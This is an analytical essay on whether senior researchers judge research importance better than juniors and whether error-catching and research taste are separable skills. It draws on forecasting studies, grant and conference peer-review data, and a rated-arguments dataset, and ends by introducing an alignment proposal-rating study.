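A rater may not need to do research in a field to judge its questions. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise have enough skill and unwritten knowledge to take full part in an activity. American Scientist (2008) gives the example of being able to perform experiments in a specialised science. People with interactional expertise can speak a discipline's language but cannot practise the discipline, according to *Interactional Expertise* from the University of Waterloo's CoLab.

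Collins gained the second kind by spending decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In a test published in 2006, nine physicists read two sets of answers to questions about the field, one by Collins and one by a gravitational-wave physicist. Seven could not tell which was which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

Reading papers does not give a person the same knowledge. Joseph Weber was a pioneer of gravitational-wave research, but most physicists had rejected his claims to have detected the waves. In 1996 he published a paper connecting them with bursts of gamma rays. Collins found that specialists had ignored the paper, though an outsider reading it in a physics journal would have had every reason to take it seriously. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) summarises Collins and Evans's scheme, in which someone who knows a field only from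 its literature may not know what is important to it.

If this is right, outsiders can learn taste, but only by talking with patient insiders over a long time. The kind of checklist that helped novices catch errors would not be enough. Senior researchers who have stopped running experiments might also keep their sense of what matters, though they may gradually become worse at judging what a team can do in six months.

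But Collins passed the test by answering as physicists would, so his result shows only that a person can absorb a community's judgments. If the community is wrong about what matters, anyone who learns from it will be wrong too. For gravitational waves the risk was small, since the physicists agreed on what they were looking for and eventually found it. In a pre-paradigmatic field, schools disagree about what matters, and a newcomer may learn the taste of whichever school's members they happen to talk to.

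### Three ways of scoring taste

To compare the taste of senior and junior raters, researchers have asked them to predict the results of studies, checked whether work they rated highly later became influential, and measured how closely they agree with their peers.

Predictions are the easiest to mark, because the result usually arrives within months and either matches or doesn't. But a rater could predict every result of a dull research programme without knowing what was worth studying. A result that everyone can predict may not be worth obtaining. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) discusses an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and counted how many people returned them. Economists predicted return rates of 69% for wallets with no money, 69% for those with about $13 and 66% for those with $94. The actual rates were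 39%, 57% and 66%. An economist could have made these predictions and still judged correctly that the study was important. Evans and colleagues suggest using such forecasts to measure how surprising a new result is.

Later influence comes closer to what taste is supposed to detect, because it reflects whether other people used the work. Researchers usually measure it by counting citations, but papers also get cited because their topic is fashionable, their authors are famous, or they contain mistakes that many people refute. A failed experiment that saves five other teams from a dead end may get very few citations. Citations also take years to accumulate, unfunded proposals seldom get any, and a high rating can itself lead to more of them.

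Scoring raters by their agreement with peers doesn't test whether the peers are right, though it is appealing in a new field because it is easy and needs no waiting. A rater who sees the value of an idea ten years before everyone else will score badly for most of that time. Someone with no opinions may score very well by guessing what colleagues will say.

### Who can predict results

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists DellaVigna and Pope tested whether eminent academics are better at forecasting. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Each group worked under a different condition, such as a higher rate of pay, a donation to charity for each point, or a message about how well others had done. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academics the results of three conditions and asked them to predict the average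 score in each of the other 15.

Academic rank, citations, field and experience with this kind of experiment did not correlate with the accuracy of academics' forecasts. The typical academic missed by about 170 points, on a task where workers scored around 2,000. The average of all the academics' forecasts missed by only about 95 points and was more accurate than 96% of the individuals. As a group, the academics came closer to the true scores than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the conditions by effectiveness, and a ranking is mostly what a funder needs when choosing between projects.

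Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*, cautions against concluding too much from the finding that the academics' field made no difference. The three fields may all teach the relevant knowledge, or each may teach a different part of it. The task was also simple enough for anyone to imagine doing, so specialists had little chance to use what they knew.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found much the same in a larger set of forecasts. They analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had reported results, on a platform that collects predictions of social science results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field of the study did not help, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate. Forecasters who did well on one study tended to do well on others, so the skill is real. But an organiser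 would have to find skilled forecasters by testing them, as with the novice reviewers at ICML, because their CVs reveal little about this skill.

Specialists may even be worse, if they want their field's results to be true. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees to predict the outcome of attempts to repeat six published experiments. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeated experiment would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five with results did. Each forecast's score was the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. The researchers scored 0.40 over all their forecasts, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering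 50% every time.

Experience had opposite effects depending on how Benjamin and colleagues measured it. Researchers with a higher h-index, a combined count of papers and citations, were somewhat more accurate, though the correlation was only 0.15. But on the question about significance, researchers scored worse on studies in their own specialty (0.61) than on other studies (0.52), a borderline difference that could be due to chance. Because every attempt failed, anyone inclined to pessimism would have scored well. Researchers with a higher h-index might have better judgment, or they might only have seen more disappointments. Benjamin and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations if some of the attempts had succeeded.

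Specialists have predicted similarly poorly in other studies. *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues, 2020) found that oncologists could hardly tell trials that would succeed from those that would not, with an AUC of 0.52. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covered a trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, predicted its results better than experts in biosecurity or virology did.

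Researchers do have some idea which results to believe. Evans and colleagues gathered 104 papers with forecasts of research results, and found that average forecasts of whether a finding would replicate correlated with the outcomes at 0.47, or 0.54 when forecasters traded bets on a market. But most of this evidence comes from social science, where people can draw on ordinary knowledge of human behaviour. Nobody has ordinary knowledge of what happens inside a language model, so specialists in alignment may have more of an advantage.

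### Who can pick influential projects

Grant review is closer to the work of judging alignment proposals, because reviewers see a plan and decide if it deserves money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sends applications to panels of scientists and converts their scores into percentiles, where 0 is the best. In an analysis of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with about 15% fewer citations, even among applicants with similar publication records, experience and institutions. The panels' scores apparently reflected information in the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

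Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Among these, the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity and distinguished grants with above-average citations from the rest with an AUC of 0.54. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

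The two analyses are compatible. Over thousands of grants, each percentile point worse in score went with nearly ten fewer citations on average, but grants with identical scores differed so much that the score was little help in comparing any two of them. The panels also seem to find weak proposals easier to recognise than the best ones. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, similarly concluded from 52 published experiments that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. Boudreau's explanation is that reviewers cannot observe a submission's importance when they read it, so they have to predict it from existing knowledge in their field, and this is hardest for work that goes beyond that knowledge.

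A panel's score combines the views of several people, so it can't show whose judgment was best. Franzoni and colleagues studied 16,636 individual evaluations of 5,769 proposals submitted to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, between 2012 and 2018. They used a language model to measure how similar each proposal was to the reviewer's own earlier publications. They followed the funded projects for at least five years and statistically corrected for the lack of outcomes for rejected proposals.

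Only scores from reviewers who worked close to the topic strongly predicted publications, citations and attention outside academia. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature*, the most prestigious journals, had more influence on which proposals the foundation funded, but they did not predict outcomes any better. If seniority works like prestige, a committee would do better to defer to the members who work closest to the topic than to its most eminent member.

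This contradicts the forecasting studies, in which knowledge of the topic did not help. One reason may be that biomedical proposals are too technical for outsiders to follow, whereas anyone can imagine returning a wallet. Another may be that citations come largely from other specialists, so a reviewer from the same specialty, who shares their tastes, may predict what they will cite without knowing what is valuable. The foundation also chose who reviewed what, and may have given close specialists the mainstream proposals, which are easier to judge. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) describes a trial meant to rule out this last explanation by assigning proposals to reviewers at random. It was due to end in March 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

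In Franzoni and colleagues' data, specialists were usually right when they disliked a proposal, but the proposals they liked best often did much worse than they expected. Specialists may overestimate the importance of their own field, or they may be promoting it deliberately.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to separate knowledge from favouritism on the NIH's review panels. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. Permanent and temporary panel members are similarly qualified, but permanent members have more say. So Li could compare two applicants who had been cited by the same number of members, but one of whom happened to have been cited by more permanent members. If that applicant does better with work of the same quality, closeness must have helped for some reason other than merit. To estimate the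 quality of applications the NIH had turned down, Li looked for articles the applicants later published on the same subject.

Li found that reviewers were both better informed about work in their own area and biased in its favour. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so a funder that excluded everyone with an interest in the topic would probably choose worse projects. According to Franzoni and colleagues' summary of Li, these reviewers helped panels recognise strong proposals but not weak ones. Franzoni and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their own work, so it is not clear whether specialists are better at recognising strong proposals or weak ones.

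An experiment at Harvard found a bias in the other direction. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned 150 short medical research proposals to 142 scientists, for a total of 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, without telling them who had written each proposal. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel proposals, which combined topics that earlier papers had not. Krisch reports in *Tough Crowd* that Stephen Gallo and colleagues found something similar among other grant reviewers, with the harshest criticism often coming from those who knew the field best.

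The results may differ because NIH reviewers knew whose applications they were reading and the Harvard reviewers did not. A specialist who can't see the applicant's name mainly notices more problems, but loyalty to a familiar line of work may outweigh those problems when the name is visible. The specialists' harshness could then be error-catching, if they were marking down real flaws in the planned experiments, but a single overall score can't show whether a reviewer objected to a proposal's methods or its question. The penalty for novelty is more worrying, since an AI system trained on such scores would learn it too.

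### Ideas before and after the work

Few studies have rated the same idea both before and after the project is carried out. Chenglei Si and colleagues did so in natural language processing, the field that produced language models and is much closer to alignment than medicine is. In 2024, they asked 49 researchers to write research ideas, had a language model write others on the same topics, and gave both sets to 79 expert reviewers without revealing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

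For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, 24 from the language model and 19 from people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their initial lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of these measures.

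The reviewers who first judged the proposals seem to have missed how badly some would work in practice. People reading a finished paper could see whether the method beat a sensible baseline, how much computing it needed, and which experiments the plan had left out. In terms of the rough formula, the proposal reviewers overestimated *a*, the chance of a clear and useful answer, even though they were specialists, who should have some advantage in judging it. They overestimated it especially for machine-generated ideas, which were written convincingly but without any experience of doing the work.

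The fall in the novelty scores is odd, since trying an idea doesn't make it less new. Perhaps reviewers recognised the method more easily once they saw it in detail. Or perhaps disappointing results lowered their opinion of everything about the paper, which could happen even to a project that had been well worth attempting. The second set of scores is also only expert opinion, given soon after the work, so it doesn't show which ideas would have mattered in five years. With 43 projects, Si and colleagues could not say much about whether senior reviewers predicted the results better than junior ones.

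### Whether seniority narrows taste

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth triumphs mainly because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. They compared the small fields of 452 star life scientists who had died while still active with similar fields whose stars were still alive. After a star's death, the star's collaborators published much less in the field. Other researchers published about 8% more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Most of these newcomers came from outside the field, rather than being the star's rivals within it, and drew on different earlier work.

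Outsiders with valuable ideas had apparently stayed away while the star was alive. If the star's taste had been reliable, we might expect the field to get worse after the star died, or at least not to gain so many successful papers from people the star had not worked with. The same thing could happen in alignment, where a few senior researchers founded many of the research programmes that others now follow.

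Studies of ageing support this too, though less strongly than Planck's remark would suggest. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, searched the text of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 for newly introduced terms and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, found that as researchers get older, they cite older work and become more likely to criticise new work. But Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how soon British scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution. Messeri (1988) found older scientists among the early supporters of plate tectonics, while it was still controversial. They may have felt freer to take the risk because their careers were already established.

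Packalen and Bhattacharya also found that the papers most likely to try new ideas had a young first author, who usually does most of the work, and a more experienced last author, who usually supervises it. This is hard to explain if seniority only makes taste worse. Senior researchers may be slow to take up new ideas alone but good at recognising which of a student's ideas deserve support. Or adventurous students may choose adventurous supervisors, in which case the supervisor's experience adds nothing.

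Selection complicates all comparisons by age. Researchers whose projects keep failing tend to leave, so those who remain after thirty years might have better taste than beginners even if nobody's taste improved. Selection can also lower the senior group's taste, because committees may promote people whose opinions cause no trouble. A researcher who became famous for one idea also has a reason to keep working on it that a newcomer lacks. Measuring how experience affects taste would require scoring the same people's judgments over many years, as Callaham and McCulloch did for reviews. None of these studies of grants or forecasts did so.

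Azoulay and colleagues' results are also better evidence about power than about judgment, because a star with excellent taste could have had the same effect on outsiders by being eminent and having loyal collaborators. A star may keep newcomers out by rejecting their papers and grant applications, or newcomers may stay away because they expect to lose an argument with the field's leading figure. Few of the stars were editing journals or sitting on NIH panels when they died, so most were not blocking anyone directly. Newcomers were more hesitant to enter fields where the star's collaborators held such positions, and where the existing researchers formed a close group.

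A funder can separate a senior researcher's taste from their power by collecting their ratings privately and counting them as one opinion among many. Students would then have no reason to avoid topics that person disapproves of. But if a company uses the ratings as a reward signal, it gives that person a new kind of power. An AI system that produces thousands of proposals would learn to stop suggesting whatever they dislike, and no outsiders would be there to try those ideas later.

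## Whether scores show two separate skills

Some journals, funders and conferences ask reviewers to score separately how well a study supports its conclusions and how much it matters. It is hard to tell from these scores whether error-catching and taste are separate skills, because the scores rate the paper rather than the reviewer's abilities, and because ordinary faults in rating can make the number of skills look larger or smaller than it is.

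### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence for two separate skills would be people who are good at one and poor at the other. Researchers could look for them by giving raters papers with planted errors and old proposals whose results the raters don't know. Each rater would get one score for finding errors and another for picking the proposals that turned out well. If the scores were unrelated, a company could not assume that its best error-catchers also had good taste. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

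It would also help to know what predicts each skill. If training in statistics raised the error totals but not the taste totals, and years of talking with specialists did the reverse, a single ability would be unlikely to explain both. The studies of reviewers and funders hint at such differences. For example, a checklist helped novices catch reporting gaps, while working close to a topic helped reviewers predict citations. But those studies tested different people on different tasks, so they can't show whether one person can be strong in one skill and weak in the other.

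Most published scores, including the two sub-scores collected in *TASTE*, describe papers or proposals, not the people rating them. If careful teams also tend to choose good questions, even a rater who judges both errors and importance perfectly will give correlated scores, and the correlation will reflect a fact about the teams. At best, such data show whether raters make two different judgments, not whether some people are better at one than the other.

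### Correcting for noise

Noise in the ratings weakens any correlation between them. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects the thing being measured and not noise. If the reliabilities of both scores are known, there is a standard correction:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

The correction works because noise makes each score vary more without making the two vary together, as long as the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other.

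Short, unreliable tests can make two nearly identical skills look only loosely related. Suppose 50 raters take both tests described above, and their totals correlate at 0.45. Each test is short and has a reliability of only 0.5. Dividing 0.45 by the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 gives a true correlation of 0.9, so the two skills are nearly the same.

With only 50 raters, though, the margin of error for the observed correlation runs from about 0.20 to 0.65, or from 0.4 to 1.3 after correction. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the results would fit anything from two fairly distinct skills to a single one. The researchers would need longer tests or many more raters to narrow the range.

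### The halo effect

The correction is unreliable if the noise in the two scores has a common source. One such source is the halo effect, the tendency for an overall impression to influence the scores for separate qualities. A reviewer who likes a clever idea may read the methods charitably, and one who finds duplicates in the test data may lose patience and judge the question dull too.

Comparing one reviewer's soundness score with another reviewer's importance score for the same paper can reveal the halo effect. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.5 when they come from the same reviewer but at only 0.1 when they come from different reviewers, and each score has a reliability of 0.2. Dividing 0.5 by 0.2 to correct for noise gives 2.5, which is impossible for a correlation, so the noise in a single reviewer's two scores must be shared. The same correction turns 0.1 into 0.5, which suggests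 that soundness and importance are related but distinct, and that each reviewer's own impression of the paper made them seem more closely related than they are.

This comparison can't remove the effect of impressions that reviewers share. If all reviewers like well-written papers, good prose will raise one reviewer's soundness score and another's importance score.

### Journals that separate evidence from importance

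Some journals avoid the problem by asking for only one of the judgments. According to a review posted on PREreview, *PLOS One* pioneered asking reviewers to assess whether an article is sound and to ignore its impact.

The journal *eLife* rates the significance of an article's findings and the strength of its evidence separately, using words. The terms for significance run from "useful" to "landmark", and those for evidence from "inadequate" to "exceptional". Editors and reviewers choose the terms for the first version of an article and reconsider them if the authors revise it. In *The eLife Model*, Adamson compared the first and final versions of 2,051 articles. The evidence rating improved in 43.8% of them and the significance rating in 20.3%. Adamson argues that new experiments can strengthen a claim, but the implications of the work depend on the original question, which revision rarely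 changes.

If a single impression had determined both terms, they should have improved about equally often, so the difference is fairly good evidence that people at *eLife* make two separate judgments. We learn less about how far apart those judgments are, because Adamson does not give the correlation between the terms. Significance also improved in a fifth of the articles, although few of them can have gained a new research question. Perhaps a finding matters more once the evidence for it is firm, or perhaps satisfied reviewers rate everything more generously.

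The words used in ratings add noise to the scores. *Finding the right words to evaluate research* reports an experiment in which people interpreted *eLife*'s terms less consistently than those of an alternative vocabulary. Even with the alternative, only 62% of participants put the terms for importance in the intended order, and 67% did so for the terms for strength of support.

*Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* (McGargill, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which reviewers scored 18 manuscripts in immunology and cancer biology for impact and for quality, meaning the rigour of the data behind the conclusions. Among reviewers who gave both scores, the manuscripts' average quality and impact scores correlated at 0.73. McGargill and colleagues still conclude that reviewers successfully distinguished the two, partly because ten of the 18 impact scores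 fell outside the 95% confidence band around the line predicting impact from quality.

That argument is weak because the band shows how uncertain the line's position is, and in a sample this small, random scatter alone would put about half the manuscripts outside it. If the average scores had reliabilities of 0.73, the correlation corrected for measurement error would be 1, and the scores would give no evidence of two separate skills. With 18 manuscripts, the population correlation between the uncorrected scores could also easily be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9.

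The halo effect may have raised the correlation between quality and impact scores. Reviewers scoring impact could read the quality reviews first, and were asked on their form whether the strengths and weaknesses found there had influenced them. Adding the reviewers who scored only impact left the correlation about the same, at 0.78, but this is not good evidence against the halo effect because these reviewers could see the quality reviews too.

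McGargill and colleagues also found that reviewers agreed more about quality than about impact, as we would expect if errors are easier to establish than importance. But the quality score combined 13 rating questions, on topics such as controls and statistics, while the impact score combined only five. An average of more answers is usually less noisy, so the difference in agreement may come from the number of questions.

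### Criterion scores at the NIH

The NIH has far more data. Typically three reviewers score each grant application from 1 (best) to 9 on five criteria, two of which come close to the distinction between research taste and error-catching. As defined in *NIH peer review* (Erosheva, Grant and colleagues, 2020), Significance covers whether the problem is important and what would change if the project succeeded. Approach covers whether the strategy, methods and analyses are well reasoned, but it also includes whether the project is feasible, so it is broader than error-catching.

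*How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analysed 123,707 applications from 2010 to 2013. The table shows how average scores for three of the criteria correlated with the overall impact score. Only applications that a panel discussed received an overall impact score.

| | Approach | Significance | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
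| Significance | 0.72 | | |
| Innovation | 0.68 | 0.72 | |
| Overall impact | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Significance and Innovation both concern the value of the idea. If reviewers judged that value separately from the quality of the methods, Significance scores should correlate more strongly with Innovation scores than with Approach scores, but the two correlations are the same. Unequal reliability could be hiding a difference. Approach scores varied the most, and if they were also the least noisy, noise would have weakened their correlations the least.

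Reviewers distinguish between criteria when they score. Among the five criteria, the strongest correlation was 0.75, between the investigators and their scientific environment, and the weakest was 0.55, between Significance and environment. This makes sense, because good researchers tend to work at good institutions whether or not their latest question is important. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award* reports a similar pattern in a smaller programme, where the strongest correlation was 0.63, between the applicant's mentor and the environment.

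But the procedure encourages a halo effect. The same reviewer gives all five criterion scores and an overall score. Erosheva and colleagues explain that if a panel discussion changes the reviewer's overall score, the NIH asks the reviewer to update the criterion scores for consistency. Some of the correlation may therefore come from reviewers adjusting their criterion scores to fit their overall score.

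Scoring the parts separately also does not keep a general impression from affecting the scores. Erosheva and colleagues found that black applicants received worse preliminary overall scores than white applicants despite the use of fixed criteria, which psychologists had suggested would reduce social bias. Differences in the criterion scores fully accounted for the gap. An unfavourable impression of the applicant could have lowered every score, but differences between the applications could have produced the same pattern.

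In 2025 the NIH reorganised its criteria. Reviewers now give one score for the importance of the research, which covers significance and innovation, and another for its rigour and feasibility. They no longer score the investigators and environment, and only judge whether these are adequate. The new scores match the distinction between taste and error-catching better than the old ones did, but the same reviewer still gives both scores.

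### Soundness and contribution at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is closer to alignment research, and it publishes its reviews. Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and give an overall rating. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, measured how much reviewers of the same paper agreed. Differences between papers accounted for 16.0% of the variation in individual soundness scores and 19.3% of the variation in contribution scores in 2024, and for 16.6% and 18.6% in 2025.

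Reviewers agreed slightly less about soundness than about contribution, the reverse of what McGargill and colleagues found. One explanation is that ICLR asks reviewers for a single soundness score, without specific questions about controls or statistics, so two reviewers may be thinking of different flaws. Reviewers may also agree about contribution because they follow the same fashions in the field.

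Both figures are very low. Most ICLR papers have four reviews, and averaging four scores raises the reliability to only about 0.43 for soundness and 0.49 for contribution. Agreement on the overall rating is better but still modest. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.361 between two reviewers at ICLR in 2023, and of 0.575 between the average initial scores of two separate committees at NeurIPS in 2021. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates that the acceptance decision would have flipped for about 30% of submissions to ICLR 2026 if one randomly chosen reviewer had moved the paper's overall rating by a single step.

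The scores are so noisy that a low correlation alone can't show that soundness and contribution are separate. Even if they were the same thing, one reviewer's soundness score would correlate with another's contribution score at only about 0.18, the square root of 0.160 × 0.193. Anyone could calculate the actual correlation from the public reviews, and a result well below 0.18 would be better evidence for separate judgments than anything in the NIH data.

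*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) reports that papers chosen for talks averaged 3.21 for soundness, 3.13 for contribution and 3.19 for presentation, while rejected papers averaged 2.51, 2.27 and 2.55. The conference chooses papers partly on these scores, so accepted papers would score higher on all three even if the three were unrelated. The differences therefore do not by themselves show a halo effect.

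Score changes after authors reply to their reviewers are more informative. In 2025, 10,728 ICLR reviews ended with a higher overall rating. In about seven out of ten of these, the reviewer changed no other score. Reviewers changed the soundness score in 1,325 of them and the contribution score in 1,303. At *eLife*, revision improved the judgment of the evidence twice as often as the judgment of importance, but at ICLR the two changed about equally often. The authors may have cleared up as many misunderstandings about novelty as about methods, or the reviewers may have come to like the papers more overall and then raised whichever scores seemed too low.

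Even so, ICLR reviewers give contribution more weight than soundness. Bichler and Gopal compared reviewers of the same paper in 2024. When one reviewer scored contribution a point higher than another and their other scores were equal, that reviewer's overall rating was 0.52 standard deviations higher. For soundness, the difference was 0.32. The order is reversed at the NIH, where a one-point improvement in Approach went with a 7.6-point improvement in the overall score, on a scale from 10 to 90, and a one-point improvement in Significance went with a 3.4-point improvement.

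Two institutions can therefore weight the same two judgments very differently. A company that trains an AI system on overall scores adopts whatever weighting its raters use.

### Rating arguments in parts

Much alignment research depends on arguments that no experiment can settle, such as whether a model that plays a deceptive character is deceiving anyone. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tested whether people can rate such arguments reliably. They collected 442 short texts, each defending a position on a subject such as AI safety, decision theory or ethics, and 951 critiques of those texts. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all 951 critiques, and five other people rated some.

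The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true. Centrality is how much of the position would fail if the claims the critique attacks were false, and strength is how well the critique refutes them. The raters also scored clarity, irrelevant material, whether the critique kept to a single issue, and overall quality.

One text tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique full marks for centrality, because a moral premise would defeat the position, but almost nothing for strength, because the first premise only reports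 what someone believes. Another critique, which points out that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, received nearly full marks on everything. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, gave the mistaken first critique 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall.

Judging whether an objection is central resembles research taste because both require deciding what matters, whereas judging whether it is correct only requires checking what is true. The raters' disagreements are therefore worth examining, although centrality and taste differ, since an objection can be central to an argument that wasn't worth having.

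#### What the raters disagreed about

In one test, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them, all without seeing each other's scores. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their differences, with instructions to change a score only in response to arguments, not just because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement by combining the differences across scores into one distance, where 0 means identical ratings. The raters' distances from the group's average final rating ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards.

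Large disagreements about correctness were usually easy to resolve, often because a rater had only misjudged by eye what share of the claims was true. Disagreements about how to interpret a position or a critique were harder to resolve. The raters also disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation.

Three large disagreements remained after all the discussion. In one, each side found the other's interpretation implausible. In another, raters disagreed about whether a critique raised a new problem or one the position had already taken into account. The critique was that a plan to relocate households so that every district matched the country's ethnic proportions would violate people's right to choose where they live. Raters' scores for its correctness ranged only from 0.75 to 0.87, but their scores for its strength ranged from 0.20 to 0.70.

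The remaining disagreement was about an intuition. A text argued that poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compared someone born without legs with someone whose legs the government removed at birth, and claimed that the two are equally unfree to walk. Cooper scored the critique's strength at 0.30, and the other three scored it at 0.70 or more. This disagreement also extended to correctness, which Cooper scored at 0.34 and the others at 0.90 or more, because the truth of the critique's claims depended on whether the intuition was right.

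The raters could therefore judge correctness separately from importance when the facts were easy to check, but not when the truth of a claim was a matter of judgment. They were also a small group, several of them co-authors, and their agreement after hours of discussion doesn't prove they were right.

#### Why centrality and strength had to be combined

Suppose a critique shows that approval voting, in which people may vote for several candidates, fails some criterion, but wrongly claims that the criterion is extremely important. If the critique's target is the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion, the critique is central but weak, and might score 1 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. If the target is only the claim that approval voting meets this particular criterion, the critique is strong but peripheral, and might score 0.1 for centrality and 1 for strength. Either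 way, the product is 0.1, roughly the share of the position that the critique refutes.

Raters so often agreed about how much damage a critique did but divided it differently between centrality and strength that Cooper and colleagues stopped trying to settle disagreements about the two scores separately and compared only their products. For one real critique of approval voting, Cooper gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall.

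#### How the models compared

Cooper and colleagues also had language models rate the critiques. The table compares GPT-5, which did best, with three of the human raters. Each figure is the average distance from Cooper's first ratings.

| Human rater | Critiques rated by both | Human rater's distance | GPT-5's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
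| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

On the 52 test critiques, GPT-5's ratings differed from the average final rating by 0.169, more than any person's had before discussion. The team also checked whether models ordered pairs of critiques as Cooper did, giving more weight to pairs that Cooper had scored far apart. GPT-5's error on this test was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference, perhaps because companies mainly train that ability on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

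Before seeing the other raters' scores, Cooper rechecked nearly all of the test ratings with the best models' judgments at hand. Cooper's distance from the average final rating fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Cooper felt that the 2025 models' judgments had added very little and that most of the benefit came from looking again. Nobody tested this by having a rater recheck the same critiques without the models.

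### Where the separation fails

The *eLife* revisions are the best evidence that raters can distinguish the strength of a study's evidence from its importance. The NIH and ICLR scores are consistent with that, but also with reviewers mostly recording one impression under several headings. None of these data show that different people are best at each judgment. Cooper and colleagues' data can't show this either, because six raters are too few and there is no independent answer to compare their ratings with.

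Scores most clearly fail to separate the two skills when raters have to decide how serious a flaw is. Two reviewers can agree that a fifth of a probe's test prompts are duplicates and still disagree about whether this ruins the paper, because they disagree about what the paper was trying to establish. Cooper and colleagues had the same difficulty with centrality and strength, and it also arises when a measure doesn't capture what it was meant to measure. On a form with one box for errors and another for importance, two such reviewers would record the same objection in different boxes.

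Cooper and colleagues' solution could also work for research papers. Raters could state the paper's main conclusion in their own words, list the flaws they found, and then estimate how much of that conclusion survives. If two raters wrote down different conclusions, anyone comparing their forms would know that they disagreed about the framing and had not just missed flaws the other had found.

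## What experience adds in judging alignment research

Most studies of reviewers and funders come from medicine and social science. In alignment, the fullest evidence is *TASTE*, in which ten researchers judged proposals for safety experiments. Baig and colleagues designed it to test AI models, not to compare junior and senior people. They first had to measure how much the researchers agreed with one another, and initially found almost no agreement.

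### How the researchers rated proposals

Baig and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write the proposals. They started with 93 projects that full-time researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. The model worked backwards from each project to a question that might have prompted it, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of selection reduced these to three per question, leaving 135 short proposals answering 45 questions.

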